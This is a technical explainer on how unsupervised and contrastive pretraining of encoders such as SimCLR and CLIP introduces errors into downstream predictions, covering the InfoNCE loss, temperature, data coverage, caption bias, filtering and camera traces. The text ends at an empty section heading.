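# How unsupervised and contrastive pretraining introduces errors into later predictions: data collection, pair construction and the choice of negative examples

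## How pretraining without labels works and where faults can enter

Developers build many AI systems in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train a neural network on a large body of unlabelled data, such as photographs, sound recordings, web text or recordings of brain activity. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an input into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Similar inputs should get similar embeddings. In the second stage, someone reuses the encoder for a particular job, called a downstream task, such as diagnosing a disease from scans or searching an archive of pictures. Contrastive learning, a common pretraining method, pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. A mechanical rule, with no human annotator, decides which items match.

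The goal of pretraining without labels, as Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) define it in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, is an encoder whose embeddings, used in place of the raw inputs, reduce the labelled data that a new classification task requires. The reduction can be large. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) used 1% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which left about 13 labelled pictures per class. A standard image network, ResNet-50, trained on those labels alone had the right class among its five best guesses for 48.4% of test pictures. The same kind of network reached 75.5% when it was first pretrained without labels.

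Developers can reuse an encoder frozen, keeping its weights fixed and training only a small new component on top, or fine-tune it, allowing all its weights to change. LoRA is a middle option that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark for dental images, compares all three approaches on the encoder introduced in *DINOv3* (2025). Freezing need not reduce performance, since that encoder had already achieved state-of-the-art results on many visual tasks without fine-tuning. According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a study of pretraining without negatives, one of the main uses of encoders trained on images and text is now as the frozen front end of a language model that answers questions about pictures.

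In that arrangement, the encoder limits what every later component can do. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) notes that, in theory, the language model cannot answer questions that depend on information missing from the embedding. Many systems may also share one encoder, which is why *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the possibility that all systems adapted from a common base would fail in the same way.

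### SimCLR and CLIP

SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains on images alone. For each of the N images in a training batch, the program makes two distorted copies, called views, by cropping at random, altering the colours and blurring. Each view serves in turn as the anchor, the example whose loss the program is computing. The anchor's positive is the other view of the same image, and its negatives are the remaining 2(N − 1) views in the batch, or 8,190 at the default batch size of 4,096. The encoder produces an embedding of each view, and a small extra network called the projection head maps each embedding to 128 numbers. The program computes the loss by comparing these outputs. After training, developers discard the head and keep the encoder.

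Practitioners discard the projection head after pretraining because it loses information. Chen and colleagues added random rotation to the distortions applied to training images, then trained small networks to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone. These networks were right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's output but only 25.6% using the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. Contrastive training had removed almost all information about rotation from the head's output, as it should when two views of one image may be rotated differently. However, a later task may need that information.

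CLIP, from OpenAI, applies the same scheme to pictures and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP uses separate encoders to map images and text into the same embedding space. An image's positive is its own caption, and its negatives are all the other captions in the batch. The same applies in reverse when a caption is the anchor. A batch of N pairs gives N true pairings and N² − N wrong ones. CLIP's training batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step used 32,768 true pairings and more than a billion wrong ones.

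CLIP can also classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes the candidate class names as short captions, and the program picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the newer SigLIP 2 encoders highest but still includes OpenAI's CLIP, which was released five years earlier.

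### The InfoNCE loss and its gradient

Both systems train with a version of the InfoNCE loss. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) set it up as a classification exercise: from a set containing one positive and a number of negatives, pick the positive. Write s₊ for the similarity between the anchor's embedding and the positive's, and s₁ to s_K for the similarities between the anchor and its K negatives. In SimCLR and CLIP these are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1. The loss for one anchor is

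L = −log [ exp(s₊/t) / ( exp(s₊/t) + exp(s₁/t) + … + exp(s_K/t) ) ]

where t, the temperature, is a positive constant. The fraction is a softmax: the exponentials make every similarity a positive number, and division by their sum turns them into weights that add up to 1. Call the positive's weight p₊ and the weight of negative number j pⱼ. The loss is then −log p₊, and it approaches zero as the positive takes all the weight.

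To find out what training does to each item, rewrite the loss as −s₊/t plus the logarithm of the sum, and differentiate:

∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ/t  and  ∂L/∂s₊ = −(1 − p₊)/t

Each gradient descent step lowers the anchor's similarity to each negative in proportion to that negative's softmax weight, and raises its similarity to the positive. Because the softmax weights add up to 1, the pull on the positive equals the total push on the negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, call the loss "hardness-aware" because it pushes negatives away harder the closer they are to the anchor.

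Take an anchor with one positive at similarity 0.8 and three negatives at 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2.

| Item | Similarity | Weight at t = 0.1 | Weight at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Nearest negative | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Middle negative | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.11 |
| Farthest negative | −0.2 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| Loss | | 0.31 | 0.79 |

At t = 0.1 the exponents are 8, 7, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097, 2.7 and 0.1, so the loss is −log(2,981/4,080), or 0.31. The nearest negative receives more than 99% of the total push. At t = 0.5 its share drops to 68% and the loss is 0.79. Both columns use the same embeddings, so the difference in loss does not reflect a difference in quality.

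Now suppose the anchor is a view of one beagle and the nearest negative shows a different beagle. The similarity of 0.7 was correct, but at t = 0.1 nearly all of the repulsion from the negatives goes toward reducing it. If training lowers that similarity to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the loss falls from 0.31 to less than 0.01, so the training curve shows a large improvement even though the model has lost a correct similarity.

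Wang and Liu pretrained encoders at a range of temperatures on four image collections. Accuracy rose and then fell as temperature increased, with the best results at 0.2 or 0.3. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it was 51.8% at t = 0.07, 56.4% at 0.3 and 48.3% at 1.0. Their measure of how close same-class images lie to one another rose from 0.10 to 0.27 to 0.34 over the same three settings, so the low temperature scattered the classes, as the beagle example suggests. A high temperature instead spreads the push over negatives that are already far away, and the embeddings end up crowded together. In the limit of infinite temperature, every negative gets the same push, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 39.3%. The encoder learned nothing useful in the limit of zero, where only the nearest negative counts.

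No single temperature is best in every case. Chen and colleagues got their best ImageNet result at 0.1, and CLIP learns the temperature along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07.

### Linear probes and distribution shift

The accuracies in those temperature experiments come from linear probes. A researcher freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for a labelled dataset and trains a single linear layer to predict the labels. A linear layer can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, so it succeeds only if the embedding already holds the relevant information in a simple form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique and recommended it for finding problems in a network that its loss and error rate do not reveal.

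A probe tests only for the properties its labels describe. For example, a probe trained to predict animal species provides little evidence about whether the embedding also encodes the animal's posture. Good results in one use also may not carry over to another. Among the encoders that *LeVLJEPA* compared, those with better zero-shot accuracy were worse as frozen front ends for a language model.

Probes also tend to draw their test data from the same collection as their training data, but in real use the data seldom comes from that collection. A hospital may replace its scanner, or a photo search trained on holiday pictures may have to handle night-time security footage. Distribution shift is any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. When the shift between pretraining and downstream data is large, more pretraining data may not improve results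 predictably, according to work that *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reviews.

### Four places for a fault, and a loss that registers none of them

Faults can first enter when the data is collected. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* observes that developers often choose unlabelled collections because they are convenient and easy to get. Even careful collection is selective. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. They built the list from words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added common word pairs, titles of much-searched articles and entries from a lexical database. Something with no name on that list could enter CLIP's data only through a pair whose text matched a query for something else.

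The positives are a second source of faults. The rule for making them determines which differences the encoder is trained to ignore and which cues are enough to recognise a match, and it can be wrong about both. The negatives are a third source. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) stresses that a randomly drawn negative may have the same label as the anchor. A negative may also differ from the anchor so obviously that the encoder learns little from telling them apart.

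Finally, a sound encoder can produce errors when it is reused, because of distribution shift or carelessness. *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) describes a system that rescales pixel values with exactly the statistics from pretraining, because a mismatch would shift every embedding of the frozen encoder.

The pretraining loss measures how reliably the encoder picks out the item that the program designated as the positive, not whether that designation was correct. Because the loss is averaged over the collected data, a condition that appears in one image in a million barely affects it, and conditions missing from the data don't affect it at all. The loss also doesn't measure how well the encoder works when it is reused, since that happens after pretraining ends.

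Arora and colleagues gave a reasonable argument for still trusting the loss, by proving that a low contrastive loss guarantees good average accuracy for a linear classifier. Their proof assumes that the two items in a positive pair are independent draws from one latent class (an unseen category such as "dog") and that the downstream task uses those same classes. Most of the faults above violate one of these assumptions.

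*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show that a low contrastive loss doesn't guarantee accurate later predictions. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. Each view keeps those entries and shrinks the rest by a random factor. Shrinking changes only the irrelevant entries, as an ideal distortion would, but it never flips a sign, so every view still identifies the exact string it came from. An encoder can therefore match views perfectly even if it assigns embeddings to strings in a jumbled order. Two encoders had the same loss of 4.939, but one supported a perfect classifier and the other supported one that was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A plain linear encoder with a worse loss, 5.134, reached 99.5% accuracy.

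That example is artificial, but ordinary image distortions come close to meeting its condition. Saunshi and colleagues found that a network could tell which of 5,000 same-class pictures in CIFAR-10 (the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100) an unseen view came from, with more than 99.5% accuracy. They then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture to identify it. Two modern architectures reached a far lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their downstream accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not use the pixels and classified well. With SimCLR's full set of distortions and no added pixels, all three architectures behaved much alike, and getting a low loss with poor accuracy took a training procedure designed to produce that result. The loss may therefore be a fair guide within an established training recipe.

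Sometimes the worse embedding has the lower loss. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) studied synthetic data generated from known coordinates on a sphere. When positives varied in every coordinate, a general-purpose network recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation recovered) of at least 0.99. The researchers then held one coordinate fixed within each positive pair, much as a distortion that never changes an object's shape would. For four of the five kinds of data, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25. They also proved that, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, some distorted embedding has a strictly lower loss than any faithful one. Squeezing the coordinates that vary brings positives closer together, and a small squeeze hardly reduces their separation from the negatives. Networks designed around the structure of the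 data largely avoided the problem, with R² of 0.88 or more.

Real pretraining runs show milder versions of the same mismatch. In one SimCLR comparison by Chen and colleagues, an encoder with normalised embeddings picked the positive out of 4,096 examples 87.8% of the time and scored 64.4% on a linear probe of ImageNet. A variant without normalised embeddings picked the positive more often (92.1%) but scored lower on the probe (57.0%). *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found language models whose downstream accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped improving. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), which pretrained encoders on EEG recordings of brain activity, found that downstream scores can also fall while the loss improves. Between the 29th and 49th pass through the data, one model's loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 while its downstream score after fine-tuning dropped from 59.05%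 to 57.07%. Another model lost more than a point on a linear probe as its loss declined, so the damage was already present in its frozen embeddings.

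## What is missing, rare or badly described in the collected data

An attribute that seldom helps to tell the collected items apart barely affects the contrastive loss, so the encoder may not represent it even though a later task depends on it. Unlabelled data is cheap, so the obvious remedy is to collect more, which works best when the extra data resembles the data the encoder will later be used on.

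### More images, and images of other things

In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2022), Cole, Yang and colleagues pretrained SimCLR encoders on nested subsets of 50,000 to a million images from each of four collections. ImageNet and Places365 contain everyday objects and scenes, iNat21 contains photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, and GLC20 contains remote-sensing images of the ground. They tested the encoders with linear probes and fine-tuning. Increasing the pretraining set from 50,000 images to 250,000 often raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but doubling it from 500,000 to a million usually added only one or two.

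The kind of image mattered much more. The table gives linear-probe results, in percent, for encoders each trained on a million images. The GLC20 column shows mean average precision, and the others show accuracy.

| Pretraining images | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 | GLC20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNat21 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Places365 | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
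| GLC20 | 18.7 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 76.9 |

The highest score in every column occurs where the pretraining and test images come from the same collection. The encoder pretrained on GLC20, which has only 16 classes, scored five points higher than the ImageNet encoder on remote-sensing images, but it scored the lowest of the four encoders on everything else.

Mixing collections did not produce a more general encoder. A species probe on an encoder pretrained with 250,000 iNat21 images was right 45.1% of the time. Adding 250,000 ImageNet images to the pretraining data lowered this to 44.4%, while adding 250,000 more iNat21 images raised it to 47.7%. Pretraining on a million images drawn equally from all four collections gave 41.0%. The only gain from mixing was a small one on Places365, where adding ImageNet images raised the score from 48.5% to 49.0%.

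Cole and colleagues suspect that pictures from different domains are too easy to tell apart. A satellite image and a photograph of a frog look so different that an encoder can separate them without learning much about frogs. They did not test this explanation. Their experiments use datasets up to roughly the size of ImageNet, and mostly one method and one architecture. They warn that much larger datasets and models may behave differently.

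In those experiments, a larger collection also meant a longer training run. Hammoud, Das and colleagues (2024), in *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning*, separated the two effects by fixing the number of images an encoder processes, counting repeats. With that number set at 50 million, SimCLR scored 38.0% on CIFAR-100 when it cycled through 5,000 of the collection's images and 58.6% when it cycled through all 50,000. All seven pretraining methods they tried also did better with more distinct images.

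In one experiment, SimCLR reached 72.3% accuracy after pretraining on 65,000 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. Adding 65,000 more pictures of the same classes raised its accuracy, even when they came from web searches or an image generator, though generated pictures helped less. Adding 65,000 pictures of other classes instead lowered its accuracy by about one point, whatever their source.

A much larger collection did not make up for the mismatch either. Hammoud and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 for a single pass through the 98 million photographs of YFCC100M and another for about 77 passes through ImageNet, so both processed the same number of images. With SimCLR, the YFCC100M encoder scored 57.3% on ImageNet and 58.9% on pet breeds, while the ImageNet encoder scored 64.5% and 79.5%. Even an encoder trained on only 128,000 different ImageNet pictures nearly matched the YFCC100M encoder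 on ImageNet (56.9%) and beat it on pets (73.9%). The YFCC100M encoder scored higher than the full ImageNet encoder only on Places365, by 50.1% to 48.8%.

These results mainly concern how to use limited computing power. One pass over 98 million images is a short training run, and a developer with more computing power can make several. The pets test also favours ImageNet, because more than a hundred of its classes are dog breeds. Still, the size of a collection is a poor guide to whether it covers a particular task.

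### Images with too little detail

Some collections cover the right subject, but the images are of poor quality. Cole and colleagues degraded the ImageNet images used for pretraining, then trained and tested the probes on clean ones. Halving the resolution and then enlarging the images to their original size cut SimCLR's accuracy by about 15%, and reducing the resolution to a quarter cut it by about 34%. Severe JPEG compression and random pixel noise reduced accuracy far less.

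By contrast, networks pretrained with labels lost much less from low resolution, and heavy JPEG compression hurt them more than halving the resolution did. Experience with labelled training is therefore a poor guide to which defects a contrastive encoder will tolerate. Cole and colleagues suggest that downsampling removes texture, an important cue for this type of network. In these experiments, every picture had the same defect. If the defect varies with the camera or the hospital, the encoder can also learn to recognise where an image came from.

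Pretraining on sharp pictures of the right subject may still not teach a model to make fine distinctions. On iNat21, SimCLR did about as well as a network trained with labels at telling kingdoms apart, such as plants from animals. But it identified the species correctly only 49.3% of the time, against 79.1% for the network trained with labels, though both had learned from pictures of all 10,000 species. Cole and colleagues hypothesize that subtle features seldom help to tell two randomly chosen images apart, so the contrastive loss gives them little weight. SimCLR's colour distortions might also destroy cues that identify species, but SimCLR showed a smaller gap of the same kind on ImageNet, for which its developers had tuned those distortions.

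### One common class and many rare ones

iNat21 is at least a collection about species. In many collections the cases of interest are a small minority. Suppose 95% of a hospital's scans are normal and five rare diseases share the remaining 5% equally. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, proved that under certain conditions the embedding with the lowest possible loss places all five diseases on a single point. A probe could then separate normal scans from diseased ones but could never tell one disease from another. They call this minority collapse.

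The proof assumes an unconstrained encoder, one that can assign any embedding to any input. Embeddings have length at most 1 and at least C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes. The two items in a positive pair always share a latent class, and each negative is an independent draw from the whole dataset. One class makes up a fraction λ of the data, and the others split the rest equally.

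The argument first reduces the problem to placing C points on a sphere. Spread within a class only adds to the loss, so the best encoder gives every member of a class the same embedding, with length 1. With a very large number of negatives, the lowest loss that such an arrangement can reach is

L = Σᵢ λᵢ log( 1 + Σⱼ λⱼ exp(μᵢ·μⱼ − 1) )

where λᵢ is the share of class i, μᵢ is its point and μᵢ·μⱼ is the similarity between two classes. The rare classes are equally frequent, so at the optimum they all have the same similarity to the common class, a, and the same similarity to one another, b. With one common and two rare classes the three points lie on a circle, and b = 2a² − 1. Moving both rare classes away from the common one, beyond a certain point, therefore brings them closer to each other.

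Class frequencies determine which separation matters more. If one class makes up 90% of the data and two others 5% each, an anchor and a random negative pair the common class with a rare one in 18% of draws, and the two rare classes with each other in only 0.5%. Training therefore pushes a rare class away from the common one 36 times as often as it pushes the two rare classes apart. The farthest point from the common class is the opposite point on the sphere, so both rare classes end up there. The optimal similarities for three classes change with the common class's share as follows:

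| Share of the common class | Rare to common (a) | Rare to rare (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 50% | −0.63 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with their version of the InfoNCE loss, collapse is certain once the common class makes up at least 92.92% of the data. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the 90% row shows that rare classes can practically coincide below it. The InfoNCE threshold holds for any number of negatives and for two or more rare classes. In the general theorem, which covers a family of losses, the threshold may approach 100% as the number of negatives grows.

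There is little experimental evidence for the theory. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with two-dimensional embeddings on 2,700 images of one CIFAR-10 class and 150 each of two others. The embeddings of the two rare classes were nearly identical and opposite those of the common class, as the theory predicts. But they used labels to choose the positives, treating all images of a class in the batch as matches. Ordinary pretraining uses only distorted copies of the same image, which pull a class together much less.

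Their InfoNCE loss also has no temperature, which amounts to setting t = 1. Dividing the exponent in the formula above by 0.1, a typical setting for SimCLR, and keeping the 90% share gives an optimal similarity between the rare classes of about −0.33, so they stay well apart. At that temperature, exact collapse would require the common class to make up all but a few billionths of the data. A low temperature concentrates most of the repulsion on the nearest negatives, and two rare classes at the same point would be each other's nearest negatives. Full collapse is therefore unlikely in encoders trained the usual way, but rare classes still sit closer together than they would in balanced data.

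### Rare combinations and larger models

Two attributes can each be common while their combination is rare. Web photographs show many men and many people with blond hair but few blond men, and most of the pickup trucks in them are in the countryside. An encoder trained on such data can learn to recognize one attribute by another that usually appears with it, which fails for people or objects that don't fit the pattern.

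*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether larger encoders learn the finer distinction. It covers 194 public CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 24 different training sets, all used for zero-shot classification without further training. In CelebA, the models classify whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and the hard group is usually blond men. In UrbanCars, they classify a car as a city or country type. The UrbanCars pictures are composites in which the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may each suggest the wrong type. Models are scored on worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of class and other features a model handles worst.

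The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order by size and by score, and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Parameter count predicts ordinary accuracy well but does not predict accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars. Large models often differ from small ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. Scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by 4.2 points on average, but the results varied widely, with gains in 12 comparisons and losses in 13. In one SigLIP 2 series, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4%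 and then rose to 50.4% as the model grew. These results are better evidence that size is an unreliable guide to worst-group accuracy than that scaling up reduces it.

For UrbanCars pictures in which the background and the object both fit the car, accuracy rose with model size (a correlation of 0.52). When both conflicted with the car, the correlation was only 0.16. The correlation between accuracy and training-set size was about the same in both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

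Someone choosing a model by its ordinary accuracy would not see how badly it does on its worst group. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the second model was systematically misled.

Scaling up a model also fails to help with some languages. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026), a larger encoder raised the agreement score by 0.033 for Arabic and 0.039 for Chinese, but lowered it by 0.056 for Basque and 0.076 for Luxembourgish. The study attributes the declines to the near absence of Basque and Luxembourgish from the training data, which a larger encoder cannot make up for. If the only problem were that the software splits words in some languages into more pieces, the extra capacity should have helped all four.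 The study calls for collecting data in Basque and Luxembourgish.

### Captions that cover only part of the picture

A dataset can include an image but pair it with a poor description. One COCO caption reads "A black Honda motorcycle parked in front of a garage". An encoder can match that caption to its photograph without representing the garage door, the weather or anything else the caption leaves out. Web captions are typically this short.

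Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, found that encoders trained on such captions rely heavily on the opening words of a text. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on matching photographs with detailed descriptions that were short enough for the encoders to process in full. Adding "This is a photo." before a two-sentence description made all four models less accurate, and the accuracy of the two SigLIP models dropped sharply after one or two repetitions of the added sentence. Swapping the description's two sentences also made every model less accurate, with SigLIP 2 losing the most, 8.5 points.

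Fine-tuning on long captions did not fix the problem. Long-CLIP is a version of CLIP extended to longer texts and fine-tuned on captions averaging about 169 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of the test descriptions, its accuracy fell by 9.7 points. When they deleted the first sentence instead, it fell by 17.1 points. The deletion is weaker evidence because swapping sentences removes no information, while the first sentence usually summarises the picture and any reader would do worse without it.

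Long captions, whether written by people or language models, tend to open with a one-sentence summary. During fine-tuning, the model can find the right image from that sentence alone and ignore the rest. With Long-CLIP, adding correct details to the summary slightly lowered the average similarity between matching images and text, from 0.320 for the summary alone to 0.308 for the whole description.

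Lavoie and colleagues changed only the text used in fine-tuning. Long-CLIP trains on each full caption and, separately, on its summary. Lavoie and colleagues replaced the summary with the caption's remaining sentences, which raised image retrieval accuracy on the Urban1k benchmark from 82.7% to 92.6% with the same amount of training. Their final version also samples sentences at random and shifts them to later positions. It lost 3.5 points instead of 9.7 when the first and fourth sentences were swapped, but versions built on SigLIP and SigLIP 2 still lost more than six.

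This comparison shows that summaries at the start of long captions sustain the bias during fine-tuning. The claim that short captions create the bias during pretraining is an inference that fits the behaviour of all four original encoders. Testing it would require pretraining matched encoders on short and long captions, which Lavoie and colleagues did not do.

### What filtering and balancing repair, and what filters remove

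Web data also contains pairs in which the text has little to do with the image. Developers commonly use an existing encoder to remove them. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data. OpenAI's CLIP embeds each image and its text, and a pair is kept only if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings exceeds a threshold. DataComp sets the threshold to keep the top 30% of pairs. The LAION collections, which were used to train several open CLIP models and the image generator Stable Diffusion, were also filtered with a threshold on CLIP similarity.

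The filter scores each pair by what CLIP already represents well, so encoders trained on the filtered data can end up with the same gaps as CLIP. Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs and examined what it removed. English made up 35.5% of the texts in a random sample, and 48% of the English texts passed. Since the filter keeps 30% of pairs overall, English must make up about 57% of what remains, and only about a fifth of the texts in other languages can have passed. Among those languages, Western European ones passed most often.

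The filter also changed which people appear in the data. In about 11,000 pictures with a single face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Texts containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than texts with other identity terms. Among faces grouped by similarity to reference photographs, the Asian group had the lowest pass rate. The White group was by far the largest but passed less often than the Black and Latino groups, so the filter did not always favour the majority.

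These group labels come from software guesses or simple keyword matches. Hong and colleagues note that websites also differ in how carefully they describe images, so a lower pass rate may partly reflect worse captions. They audited the data but did not train encoders to measure how much the missing pairs matter.

Filtering seems to improve recognition. In the comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 77.3% on ImageNet, against 54.0% for models trained on CommonPool-1B, which the paper classes as unfiltered. On the worst CelebA group, the scores were 81.1% and 52.7%. On UrbanCars, where two misleading cues occur together, both sets of models averaged 62.0%. These averages cover different mixtures of architectures, but they show no benefit from better-matched captions on UrbanCars.

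Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, 25 points more than models trained on 2.5 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone. That is doubtful, because DFN-2B, which comes from a similar learned filter, reached only 62.8%. DFNDR-2B also adds training signals, such as synthetic captions and the embeddings of stronger models, and these may account for much of the difference.

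Balancing addresses a different fault, the dominance of common subjects. Radford and colleagues had already limited each of CLIP's search queries to 20,000 pairs. MetaCLIP, a series of open datasets and models from Meta, applies the same idea to Common Crawl by matching texts against a list of concepts and limiting how many pairs each common concept contributes. According to the conference slides for *MetaCLIP 2*, training on the raw distribution would produce a bad model because common concepts dominate the data. *MetaCLIP 2* also rejects filtering with a trained model and so avoids the inheritance problem in DataComp.

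The first MetaCLIP data was in English, and English-only training leaves out about 60% of the web, according to Meta FAIR's project page. In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to extend the method to other languages. They note that no method was available for curating non-English data and that existing multilingual CLIP models did worse in English than English-only models.

Balancing how often each concept appears in the data does not balance how often concepts appear together. If a dataset limits the number of pairs that mention pickup trucks, most of the remaining images of trucks still show them in the countryside. In the comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, models trained on the Meta CLIP 2 data had an average worst-group accuracy of 84.2% on CelebA, among the best results, but only 49.7% on UrbanCars. Of two such models with the same image resolution, the smaller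 scored 76.8% on UrbanCars and the larger scored 31.2%.

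## Traces of how data was recorded that become features

Cameras, file formats and laboratory scanners leave small, regular patterns in images that are unrelated to what the images show. If most of the football photographs in a collection were taken with long lenses, the pattern those lenses leave is correlated with football, and an encoder can lower its training loss by representing that pattern. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it works on the training data but is not what the task is about. This one fails when someone photographs a match with a phone. A shortcut can also stop an encoder from learning harder cues, a problem known as feature suppression.

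### What CLIP encodes about a camera

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 public encoders for such traces. Of these, 24 were trained on captioned images (versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), 11 on images with class labels and 12 on images alone. They recompressed each ImageNet picture with one of six mild JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained linear probes to predict the setting from the frozen embedding. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but probes on the best caption-trained encoders were right more than 80% of the time. Probes on encoders trained on images alone were generally the least accurate.

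Testing for camera traces is harder, because the subject of a photograph can reveal which camera took it. Ramos and colleagues therefore blanked out the central 95% of each picture in a set of Flickr photographs, and put each photographer's work entirely in either the training or the test data. Using only the border, every caption-trained encoder still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

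An embedding can contain a trace without causing errors, so the researchers also tested whether the traces interfere with matching pictures by content. For each test picture (the query), a program finds the most similar pictures in a labelled collection and predicts their most common class. In the favourable arrangement, pictures of the query's class have the same JPEG setting as the query, and all other pictures have a different one. The unfavourable arrangement reverses this, so only pictures of other classes share the query's setting. Both arrangements use the same photographs, so a gap in accuracy can only come from the processing.

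JPEG compression made the largest difference, followed by sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained with captions were affected most, and those trained only on images were affected least. When the whole collection was processed one way and the query another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Conventional robustness tests use this setup and miss the problem because every candidate match is at the same disadvantage.

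Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching one from the other type of camera. All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder dropped from nearly perfect results to below 85%.

### Measuring whether recording conditions go with content

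The same group looked for the cause a year later. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that encoders pick up these traces because recording conditions go with content in the training data. They measured the association with a statistic called Cramér's V, which is 0 when condition and content are independent and 1 when the association is as strong as it can be:

V = √[ χ² / ( M · min(R − 1, C − 1) ) ],  with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

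Here M is the number of images, R the number of content classes and C the number of recording conditions. The sum runs over every combination of class and condition. O is the number of images with that combination, and E is the number expected if class and condition were independent.

Suppose two cameras took 100 football photographs and 100 kitchen photographs. If each camera took half of each kind, Cramér's V is 0. If the first camera took 75 of the football photographs and 25 of the kitchen ones, and the second took the rest, every observed count O differs by 25 from the expected count E, which is 50. Then χ² is 50 and V is √(50/200), or 0.5.

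For JPEG settings, V is 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class ImageNet (ImageNet-1k) and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 21,800 classes. Both values are small and partly due to chance. When there are more classes than settings, the expected value of V² from chance alone is about (R − 1)/M, where R is the number of classes and M is the number of images. This gives a baseline V of about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. Both measured values exceed their baselines, and ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association after a correction for chance. The baseline changes with the number of images and classes, so checking a dataset with V requires calculating its baseline first.

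Stojnić and colleagues compared published networks of four architectures, each pretrained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. Those trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about image processing and cameras, and these traces interfered more with their predictions. But ImageNet-21k also has about eleven times as many images and far more classes, and the training recipes differed slightly, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

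### Tying JPEG settings to classes

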